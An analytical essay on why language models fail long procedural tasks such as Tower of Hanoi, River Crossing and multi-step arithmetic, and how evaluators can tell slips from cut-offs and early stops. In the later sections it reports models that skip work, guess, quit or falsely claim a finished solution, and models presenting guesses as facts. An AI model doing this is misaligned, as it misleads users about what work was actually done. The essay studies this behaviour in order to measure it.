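The accuracy scores give a second test of whether p is constant. Eight disks need about twice as many moves as seven, so with a constant p, the success rate at eight disks should be about the square of the rate at seven. If Claude solved even half of the seven-disk puzzles, it should have solved about a quarter of the eight-disk ones. It solved almost none. With a 25% chance per run, one success or fewer in 25 runs would happen less than 1% of the time, so Claude's accuracy fell too suddenly for a constant rate of slips. DeepSeek-R1's decline is consistent with a constant rate. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies p = 0.993 and predicts only 3% at nine, which could easily produce no successes.

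These estimates are complicated by the simulator, which counts illegal moves as errors but passes legal moves in the wrong direction. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model from April 2025, and describes it as correct through move 22. Move 23 takes disk 5 from the first peg to the third, where a smaller disk is in the way. In the shortest solution, however, disk 5 leaves the first peg at move 16, so the attempt had already left the shortest solution or the model had the wrong position for disk 5. After this slip, the run continued with invalid moves and stopped early, at move 63, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. It ended with a false claim that all the disks had reached the third peg.

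Apple also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. Models normally choose each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens, and at temperature zero they always pick the most likely one. DeepSeek-R1 then collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with normal sampling. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but not execution slips, because the most likely token can be wrong. Repeated runs of one prompt at temperature zero also give nearly identical outputs, so 25 runs at one size provide little more evidence than one.

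Output limits therefore did not cause the Hanoi failures at eight to ten disks. Many were probably mistakes in carrying out the moves, but without the length of each move list, we can't tell what share were attempts the model ended early.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because they tend to avoid long answers, asking for shorter ones should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) on puzzles with three to ten disks, with ten trials per size. Each request asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next request started from the position the model had reached.

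The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is evidence against blaming the output cap or a tendency to save space, since no single reply had to be long. The researchers conclude that the structure of the puzzle causes the failure. But an eight-disk puzzle requires 255 correct moves whether the model gives them in one reply or fifty, so ordinary slips could produce the same result. Splitting the task can work much better when the system also catches errors, as it did in a later Hanoi run of more than a million moves.

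Tokens per request also fell at the sizes that Gemini couldn't solve. The researchers suggest that the model recognised that the task was too hard. Another possibility is that failed runs ended early and so consisted mostly of opening requests, which may need fewer tokens.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and did worse, beginning to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, and their token use stayed high. Checking only for illegal moves would have missed these failures.

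### River Crossing

Lawsen was right that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three had no solution. The revised paper removes these cases. It says that the best boat size becomes four at six pairs, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but it does not say that the removed cases were unsolvable.

Removing the unsolvable puzzles doesn't account for the failures on smaller ones. The models Apple tested mostly collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips, and their first error came as early as the fourth trip. In an example with only two pairs, Claude misapplied the rule about who may be left with whom. It rejected three legal positions as violations, then missed a real violation and presented the result as a correct solution. The answer was only five trips long, so its length doesn't explain the errors.

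*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* ran only solvable cases, again ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models in Apple's study failed to solve. It also reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The boat for four makes the puzzle easy because every pair can stay together. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back to fetch the next, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips for 100 pairs. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine exists, and the model has to search for a plan. The 100-pair result therefore shows that Gemini can give an answer of nearly 200 steps when each step follows from a simple routine, but it doesn't show that Gemini could solve a harder version of Apple's puzzle.

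Lawsen also argues that the grader punished models for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but quotes no output in which a model did so. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) report in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025), working without tools, failed every non-trivial case of River Crossing and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". If a model says this about the solvable puzzle with five pairs, its saying the same about the unsolvable one with six is little evidence that it recognised the impossibility. To test whether a model can recognise impossible puzzles, an evaluator has to mix solvable and unsolvable cases and count mistakes on both.

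### Letting models run code

Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer argue that the experiments measured a lack of tools. They gave o4-mini access to Python and asked it to solve 20 pairs with a boat for four. It simulated its first plan, which failed, then switched to keeping the pairs together and produced a valid solution. GPT-4o (May 2024), also with Python, wrote a flawed plan and didn't detect the error. With tools, both models solved the cases from two to five pairs. The evidence is individual chat sessions, so it shows that these outcomes can happen, but not how often.

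Apple's models collapsed on Hanoi at eight or nine disks. Khan and colleagues also attribute this collapse to the token cap, saying that the models failed at the point where a solution no longer fits. But at eight tokens per move, a solution doesn't exceed the cap until 13 disks, when it needs about 65,500 tokens, just over the limit.

Apple replied that it had left out tools on purpose, because well-known programs for these puzzles already exist and running one reveals little about a model's own reasoning. The result with tools matters more to a user who only needs the answer. But it can't show why the runs without tools failed, because the computer carries out the steps where the model could make a mistake or stop early.

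*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap in much newer models, on a different task with an adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 10 problems at depth 15, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 of 10. At depth 127, each solved 3 of 100. All requests at the greater depths completed, so failed requests don't explain the drop. With code, the score was 44 out of 50, even with failed requests counted as wrong. However, each problem came with 32 labelled examples, so the models may have had to work out a rule as well as apply it.

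### Collapse in later models

Utsho and colleagues extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from 2025, as well as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain size on each puzzle, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning traces didn't reliably improve accuracy.

They argue that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. On Hanoi, this doesn't follow. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant rate of slips produces a steep curve:

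| Disks | Success with a per-step accuracy of 0.998 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 88% |
| 7 | 78% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 9 | 36% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 11 | 2% |

A sharp fall in accuracy as the number of disks grows is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. Only a fall steeper than this kind of curve, such as Claude's between seven and eight disks, needs another explanation.

An evaluator could also keep the puzzle large and the answer short. The Hanoi prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a ten-disk puzzle but asks for only the first 30 moves. It gives a rule for computing each move from its number and relabels the disks in a scrambled order, so a memorised list of moves won't work. Thirty moves are far too few to reach an output cap, and a model is unlikely to stop early in such a short answer, so errors would be much easier to attribute to execution.

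### Which objections held for which puzzle

Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any solution that worked. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large cases, but a nearly shortest one is easy to find. A model that followed the instruction could have been attempting a much harder task than the one Apple graded. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", but its reply to critics doesn't mention this objection. Nobody in the exchange tested how much the wording mattered.

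| Puzzle | What the critics got right | What their objections leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Answers for 13 or more disks exceed the cap, and models sometimes stop early | Failures at eight to ten disks, far below the cap |
| River Crossing | Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat for three | Failures at three pairs, which Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve |
| Checkers Jumping | Neither the cap nor unsolvable cases applied | Failures on solutions as short as 24 moves |
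| Blocks World | The prompt asked for more than the simulator checked | Whether the models would have done better with a different prompt |

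## Experiments that lengthen a known procedure

In the puzzle experiments, a model that scored zero might have chosen a bad move, carried out a good one wrongly or stopped early. Evaluators can rule out bad planning by giving the model the complete procedure, keeping every step easy and changing only the number of steps. Apple tried this by adding the solution method to some of its prompts. Other researchers have designed whole experiments around tasks so simple that bad planning can't explain a failure.

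This still leaves slips, skipped steps, early stops and missing answers as possible causes. How well an experiment separates them depends on what the researchers recorded besides accuracy and on whether the steps stay easy as the task grows.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues gave each model two numbers, x and y, and a numbered list of steps. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values and names the result. A procedure might begin with S3 = S1 + S2 and continue with S4 = S3 − S2, where S1 and S2 are the inputs. The model has to return the last value.

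The benchmark has 55,000 procedures in ten lengths, from 5 to 95 steps. The researchers ran 15 openly available models on all of them, from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi-K2.5 with 1.1 trillion. If a run reached the 32,768-token output cap without a correct answer, they reran it with the longest context the model supports, which makes cut-offs a less likely explanation for the results.

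The main measure is first-answer accuracy, the share of outputs in which the first tagged number matches the correct result to three decimal places. The average across all models fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Across all lengths, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 60%, while two models with 7 billion parameters scored 2% or less.

A single per-step error rate can't produce both averages. If 63% of runs are still correct after five steps, per-step accuracy is about 0.91, and almost no run would be correct after 95. An average of 20% at 95 steps implies a per-step accuracy of 0.983, which would give 92% at five steps. The averages combine strong and weak models, as well as easy and hard operations, so the compounding formula doesn't apply to them directly.

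In some procedures, the steps also get harder. Some use only multiplication, and their results reach 10^190. Late in such a procedure, a single step can mean multiplying a number with well over a hundred digits by another number, which takes hundreds of smaller steps. Two 95-step procedures can therefore require very different amounts of work. On average, the models scored about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But the researchers found no consistent link between the size of the correct result and success, and conclude that size doesn't fully explain the decline.

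Addition has the opposite problem. In the example procedure printed with the prompt, every step combines the latest result with y. If the addition-only procedures follow this pattern, a 95-step one comes to x + 95y, which a model can work out with one multiplication and one addition. The largest sum in the benchmark, about 9,560, is consistent with this pattern, because inputs of up to 100 can't give more than 9,600. A model that answers such a problem correctly without listing 95 steps may have found a legitimate shortcut.

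Two further comparisons changed the work within each step. Mixing the four operations lowered accuracy by 22 points compared with using only one. When a step could use values from up to seven steps back, instead of only the previous step, accuracy fell by 24 points. The models therefore struggled to find the right earlier value as well as to handle the number of operations.

### Missing answers and missing steps

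The share of outputs with at least one properly tagged answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and the longest procedures. Since an output without a tagged answer scores zero, missing answers could account for up to 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy. The real figure is probably lower, because some of those outputs would have been wrong anyway.

Six models lost more than 55 points of accuracy as the procedure grew from 5 to 95 steps. Panda and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the models failed in different ways.

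| Model | Drop in outputs with a tagged answer (points) | Rise in outputs with too few step labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 39.9 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.4 | 53.8 |

Missing answers could explain all of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's drop in accuracy on long procedures. Qwen3-4B gave an answer nearly as often on long procedures as on short ones, so most of its extra failures must be wrong numbers. The two models have similar accuracy scores, but when they fail this way, a user would get no answer from the DeepSeek model and a wrong answer from Qwen3-4B.

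The last column, which the researchers call "under-execution", is harder to interpret because it depends on counting "Step" labels. A model gets credit for writing "Step 3" followed by a wrong value, but not for writing "S3 = 15" without a label. The prompt also contains conflicting instructions, to show every intermediate step and to output only the tagged answer. A model that follows the second instruction appears to have skipped every step.

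The outputs printed in the appendix show how inaccurate the count can be. All of them are for one five-step procedure with inputs 8 and 7 and the correct result 8. Mistral-7B first answered 12, then listed every value correctly, ending with 8, but repeated 12 as its answer. Its list has numbered lines but no "Step" labels, so the count would be zero. Olmo-3-7B worked through the procedure correctly but also labelled the two inputs as steps, giving seven labels for five steps. In another output, Olmo answered 42 with no working, probably copying the number from the prompt's example of a correctly formatted answer.

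Mistral's answer of 12 is an unsupported answer even though the response includes every step, because the model gave it before doing the work and then did not use the result. A complete set of steps therefore doesn't show that the answer came from them. An evaluator also has to check whether the answer matches the last computed value and which of the two came first.

Panda and colleagues argue that labelling quirks can't explain the trend, since under-execution rises steadily with length while accuracy falls. This argument assumes that each model labels its steps the same way at every length. But a model given 95 steps may switch to a more compact layout, which would lower the count even if the model skipped no steps. Evaluators could run a better check on the same data, because the program that produces the correct answers also computes every intermediate value. They could search each output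 for those values and find the first one that is wrong or missing.

Some models also answered very early in the output. gpt-oss-120b often did so without listing any steps. It writes its reasoning trace separately from its reply, so if the analysis covered only the reply, the model may have worked through the steps in the trace. Qwen3-4B and two others often answered within the first 100 to 200 tokens, but they usually listed all the steps first and kept writing at length after the answer. They can only have done this on short procedures, because 95 steps don't fit in 200 tokens.

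Models almost never replaced a wrong first answer with a right one. Accepting any tagged answer in the output, rather than only the first, raised accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, or about one output in 3,000. But this comparison misses corrections that a model makes before its first tagged answer, and a model that stops after answering has no chance to correct itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about how likely models are to repair an error in the middle of a computation, which the theory of compounding errors depends on heavily.

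### Running totals and self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every step is the same size. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The model gets its plan from the list of words and all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary.

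The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often. Qwen3-32B's average accuracy per turn over the 15 turns can't have been much above 0.955, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

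The models were almost perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers that the user supplied. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of supplied numbers, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. An evaluator who tests lookup and addition separately would therefore overestimate how well the models do the combined task.

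As a conversation goes on, the model has more text to process, and more of that text is likely to contain the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with made-up ones, controlled what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If length alone caused the decline in accuracy, the share of wrong replies shouldn't affect it.

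Both effects appeared. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while the very large Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest. A model becomes more likely to make errors when the conversation already contains its own errors, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

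This is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers changed the errors while keeping the task and its length the same, and their measure doesn't count an inherited wrong total as a new error. The number of errors late in a run is therefore a poor measure of how hard the late steps are. To measure their difficulty, an evaluator has to restart the model from a correct state. The position of the first error is a safer measure, because no earlier errors can influence it.

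With thinking switched on, however, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of what share of their earlier replies was wrong, even when all were. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training with rewards for correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same pattern, and the software removes earlier reasoning traces from the conversation, so the model starts each turn fresh. The researchers also read the traces and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals. This suggests that the models avoided the old errors by not building on their previous answers, rather than by finding and fixing them.

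Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their previous total before each update helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This works here because the latest total contains everything needed for the next update, but it would fail on a procedure that uses values from much earlier turns.

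Some of the zeros in these experiments came from format errors rather than slips. About a tenth of replies broke the required format. The share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which wrote its working inside the answer tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90". The researchers counted such replies as wrong because this test did not allow written working. In a version with ten words per turn, every late reply from Gemma 3 12B failed the format check because the model had run out of context. On an accuracy curve, these failures look the same as a sudden loss of the ability to add.

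### Thousands of steps in a single reply

In another test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and measured how many a model could handle while still giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed with four words, and no model got beyond six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, handled more than 100.

The table lists the results for four reasoning models from 2025. The last column shows the per-step accuracy that would give an 80% success rate at that length if no errors were repaired.

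| Model | Words in one turn | Implied per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.9999 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.9995 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.9994 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.998 |

Such long correct runs are evidence against the idea that reasoning models can't follow a simple procedure for more than a few dozen steps. The four models also differ greatly, although each would score above 99% on a test of single steps.

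However, these numbers may overstate how many steps the models carried out in sequence. The order of additions doesn't matter, and with only 100 different words, a list of 2,176 words contains each one about 22 times. A model could count how often each word occurs and multiply, which takes fewer additions and doesn't require a running total. Since the test checks only the final sum, it can't rule this out.

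Sinha and colleagues discuss a related weakness, which is that a network could in theory add the whole list in parallel. They therefore ran a second version in which each word stands for a 2 × 2 matrix and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. The order matters in this version, and no fixed-depth method is known for the general case. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices correctly without written steps, but they got through far longer chains with a reasoning trace. This agrees with the theory that serial work needs written steps. However, multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices already takes a dozen operations, so failing at that doesn't show that order was the obstacle.

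### Tedious tasks and educated guesses

The tests by Malek and colleagues are closer to everyday requests. In one, a model counts how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph, and both the list and the paragraph can grow. The scores below are pass@5, which gives a model credit for a problem if at least one of five attempts is right.

| Model | One word, short paragraph | Six words, longer paragraph |
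|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95% | 0% |

The longer paragraphs had at least 150 words. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model here, scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the lengths at which they failed are out of date. The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the ordinary one, so a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee better execution.

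The researchers acknowledge that a longer paragraph usually both adds counting steps and makes the relevant words harder to find. They separated these effects in a set of arithmetic word problems by adding sentences about people who have nothing to do with the question, which lengthened the text without adding any calculation. Models then sometimes failed to use statements they needed. An evaluator who sees only the wrong total might mistake such an omission for an arithmetic error.

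The researchers also describe models that avoided the computation. In one task, a model sees a logical formula and four ways of setting its variables to true or false, and must pick the one that makes the formula true. Evaluating the formula for each option is reliable, but the models often looked for quick ways to eliminate options and then made an educated guess. Quick elimination works on small formulas but not on large ones, so accuracy falls as the formulas grow, even if the model makes no evaluation errors.

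These guesses are unsupported answers, and multiple choice makes them hard to spot. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, or half the time if the model has correctly ruled out two. A guess at a 40-digit product that the model must write out is almost never right. A falling multiple-choice score can therefore conceal how much of the work the model had already stopped doing on smaller problems. Malek and colleagues give examples of the different failures, including a genuine error by o1 in one step of a word problem, and attribute the overall decline to a combination of causes.

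### One move per call

If a model can carry out each step but loses track in a long run, another program could keep track for it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, and asked for each move in a fresh call. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a simple rule: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model had to return the move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call.

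In such isolated calls, the model made roughly one error per thousand moves, and this rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. For the puzzle experiments, this means that individual moves don't get harder as the puzzle grows. But at that error rate, a run of a million moves would still fail, so the system needed a way to catch errors.

It used voting. For each move, the program collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

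p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes reduces the per-move error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. A run of a million moves would succeed about 35% of the time. A lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. The researchers chose a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

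The calculation assumes that the errors on a given move are independent, and they mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. One move in the full run, however, took 18 votes to settle. In the two wrong answers they print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. The position evidently made this mistake likely on every attempt.

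The program also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asked again. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for shorter ones. An early mistake can make a reply longer. In one case, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it, found three "legal" moves when there should have been only one under the rule, and repeated itself until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. The status record would show a cut-off, but the cause was the mistake near the start.

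The researchers had first used a more forgiving parser, which repaired badly formatted replies and kept them. With that parser, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves, so a broken format was often a sign of a wrong answer. Evaluators who use a lenient parser to rescue missed answers therefore also let in answers from runs that had gone wrong.

### When a single step is the obstacle

Voting helps much less with the hard moves that Pushkin and Abbé identified in Checkers Jumping. When o4-mini made one move per call with 11 pieces on each side, it solved 14% of puzzles without voting and 76% with it. With 12 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate only from 0% to 16%. LEAD, their method of combining overlapping forecasts, solved 100% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side and 56% with 12.

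The difficulty of a move had little to do with strategy. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly went wrong in choosing the move. In Checkers Jumping, most of its errors came from writing down the wrong board after choosing the right move. On the two hardest moves, a red piece joins a long row of red pieces, and o4-mini usually wrote one piece too few. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece to a long row of blue ones.

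Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the squares so that no two entries look alike, but they didn't test this. If it worked, the "hard steps" would come from the notation rather than the puzzle. Evaluators could then make a simple procedure look much harder or much easier by changing how the model has to write down the state.

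The accuracy of a step can also depend on where the model starts. In the puzzle with 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when that was the first move it made. When it started two moves earlier and wrote eight moves in a row, it got the same move right every time. Testing every step in isolation can therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could write any number of moves before each restart than when every move required a separate call.

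LEAD's improvement takes many more tokens. To solve the 13-piece puzzle, which has 195 moves, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD (about 36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million with voting alone and 460,000 with single calls without voting.

### What decomposition shows about the model

The Hanoi run shows that gpt-4.1-mini can nearly always make the next move when a short prompt gives it the rule and the correct position, so failing the whole puzzle doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't make some particular move. Fixing the failure doesn't necessarily require a larger, more capable model either, since Meyerson and colleagues chose this small one partly because it was cheap.

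The run doesn't show that the model could complete the puzzle in one reply, or why it would fail. The surrounding program stores the position, selects the next question and stops only at the end. This keeps the model from losing its place, but also from ending the list early, refusing because of the list's length or reaching the output cap. If a model fails in one reply but succeeds move by move, any of these problems could have caused the failure, and an evaluator has to read the failed replies to find out which.

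The model and the program also achieved this success together. The voting rule corrected errors that the model made and didn't notice, and the length limit discarded runs that an ordinary test would have counted as failures. The system can therefore make a million correct moves even if the model makes about a thousand errors per million. Someone who needs the correct list can rely on the system's result, but the model's error rate is the figure to compare with other studies of per-step accuracy.

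### Sums and products with more digits

Arithmetic on increasingly long numbers is the oldest test of this kind. The method is common knowledge, so researchers don't need to supply it, and they can check the result with a calculator. Models have improved more visibly on this test than on others of its kind since 2023, when GPT-4 failed many multiplications of three-digit numbers.

Two years later, gpt-4.1-mini still needed help with slightly longer multiplications. Meyerson and colleagues built a second system in which the model itself splits a multiplication into two smaller problems, splits those again, and votes on the splits and the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. In one respect, this tested the model better than the Hanoi run did, because nobody gave it the list of steps.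 But each product still required many calls.

Mohsenvand's 2026 comparison shows that these figures are out of date. It tested ten models besides the Sketchpad system, and the best of them answered 217 of 220 problems correctly. The three frontier models got every product right, so it is no longer true that language models as such can't multiply numbers of more than a few digits. Findings of this limit in GPT-4 or other early models apply only to those models.

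The frontier models may still have the problem despite this comparison. They got 20 out of 20 right on the longest products, but a model with a true success rate of only 86% would do the same about one time in twenty.

The frontier models erred only on very long sums, which is surprising because a sum of two 1,000-digit numbers takes about 1,000 steps, not many more than the 800 or so for a product of two 20-digit numbers. The sum, however, requires the model to find matching digits in two very long strings and write a third without dropping or repeating a digit. Such a slip would resemble the copying errors in Checkers Jumping more than a mistake in arithmetic. Evaluators could test for it by comparing each wrong sum with the correct one. A dropped digit shifts everything on one side of it, while a wrong carry changes a digit or two and leaves the rest in place.

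## Tests that change the instructions or the token budget

Suppose a model lists 60 of the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and then writes that the pattern continues. An evaluator can't tell from this output whether the model could have gone on, but can run the puzzle again with one thing changed. If the model writes the full list when the prompt asks for every move, it was able to do the work. If a run stopped at the output cap and finishes under a higher cap, the cap was the obstacle. If no change helps, it's more likely that the model can't do the task, though the evaluator may not have found the right change.

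Each change helps with different failures. Raising the token cap helps only the runs that reached the old cap. Telling the model to write every step targets curtailed attempts, refusals and unsupported answers. A higher effort setting usually lengthens the reasoning trace, but it can also change the model's method. Splitting the task into pieces shortens each reply, but another program may then track the position, as in the million-move Hanoi run. For an attempt curtailed after move 60, the simplest test is to ask the model to continue from move 61, because this leaves the first 60 moves unchanged.

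Instructions can also make a failure worse. If a prompt requires an exact product, a model that would have refused may make up a number instead. Evaluators therefore have to check the model's working as well as whether it answered.

### A two-by-two test on ten disks

The ten-disk move list takes about 10,230 tokens. An evaluator could compare a cap of 16,000 tokens, which leaves under 6,000 for the trace, with a cap of 64,000. At each cap, half the runs would use the ordinary prompt and half would use the same prompt with "Write out every move. Do not abbreviate." added. This table shows five possible results, with invented success rates.

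| 16,000 tokens, ordinary prompt | 16,000 tokens, every move | 64,000 tokens, ordinary prompt | 64,000 tokens, every move | Likely cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% | Cut-offs |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% | Curtailed attempts or refusals |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% | Early stops with the ordinary prompt, cut-offs when the model writes everything under the lower cap |
| 80% | 5% | 80% | 80% | Cut-offs, because the instruction makes the output too long for the lower cap |
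| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Slips, a grading fault, or early stops that the instruction doesn't prevent |

In the last case, the evaluator has to look at the outputs. A list of about 1,023 moves with an illegal one at move 212 contains a slip. A list that still ends after 60 moves is a curtailed attempt. A complete, legal list that scored zero is a missed answer.

Success rates can also hide the effect of an instruction. Suppose per-step accuracy is 0.999, so that a complete list of moves is right 36% of the time. A model that writes the complete list in only a fifth of its runs then succeeds in 7% of all runs. An instruction that makes it write the complete list every time raises the success rate to only 36%. With a per-step accuracy of 0.99, the success rate would stay near zero even if the instruction prevented every early stop. Counting the moves written would reveal the change in both cases.

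If the model isn't told the token cap, the evaluator needs to run the test only at the higher cap. A hidden cap can't affect a run before the run reaches it, so the first 16,000 tokens of each long run show what the lower cap would have produced. For the same reason, raising a hidden cap can't help a model that stops on its own after 1,500 tokens. Evaluators need separate runs only if the software tells the model its limit or adjusts the reasoning to fit the limit.

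The number of runs also affects whether a gap between conditions can be distinguished from chance. With 25 runs per condition, a gap as large as 2 successes against 7 would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 100 runs per condition, the same proportions, 8 against 28, would almost never arise by chance.

### Reports of unfinished work

A user of OpenAI's o3-mini described an informal version of this test, asking the model to explain a multiplication method and then apply it to 13-digit numbers. The model replied that doing all the steps would take a long time, and gave a wrong number. When the user insisted on the full method, the model got the product right. Another user saw DeepSeek-R1 reason that the manual calculation would take too long, then look for a hidden pattern in the numbers instead.

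The first o3-mini reply is an unsupported answer, since the model reported skipping the steps. But one session is weak evidence that the instruction fixed the problem. If the model got half of such products right with either prompt, a failure followed by a success would occur by chance in a quarter of sessions.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tried to measure such behaviour with three writing prompts. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words, but it wrote 988 when also told to be as detailed and lengthy as possible. With the same added instruction, a DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712. But when asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, GPT-4o listed only five, and its reply was shorter when it was told to be detailed.

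The study is very small, and the researchers also raised the temperature when they added the instruction, so its results can't separate the two effects. None of the prompts asked for a computation. An essay has no fixed list of steps, so a short essay may leave out less work than its word count suggests.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, reports a larger experiment. Qwen-3-Coder-30B, which produces no reasoning trace, had to fix all the type errors (places where code handles kinds of data inconsistently) in a small Python package. The experimenters ran the model 100 times at each of three error counts.

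| Errors to fix | Runs that quit | Quitting runs with no repairs at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 |

The experimenters then kept the number of errors at 258 and changed only how the prompt described the grading. When it offered credit only for a complete solution, 1 run in 100 began a repair that the type checker confirmed, compared with 41 in 100 when it offered credit for each error fixed. So the model could start the work in many runs where it otherwise wouldn't have. It is unclear whether it could finish, because no run did, and 18 of the partial-credit runs were still making repairs when they reached the 100-step limit. The task resembles a long computation in its many small steps, but differs in that each error can have several acceptable fixes.

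Developers report unfinished work in newer models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test called "Lazy investigation" and five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, two of them labeled "Cheap verification skipped". Some Anthropic staff who tried the model before release complained that it hesitated too much and stopped early. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes similar lapses in everyday internal use, in which the model skipped checks that needed almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

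These accounts are about coding and research rather than long exact computations. They make early stopping a plausible explanation for some of current models' zero scores, but evaluators can't use them to estimate how often models stop early on a 1,023-move list.

### Effort settings and matched lengths

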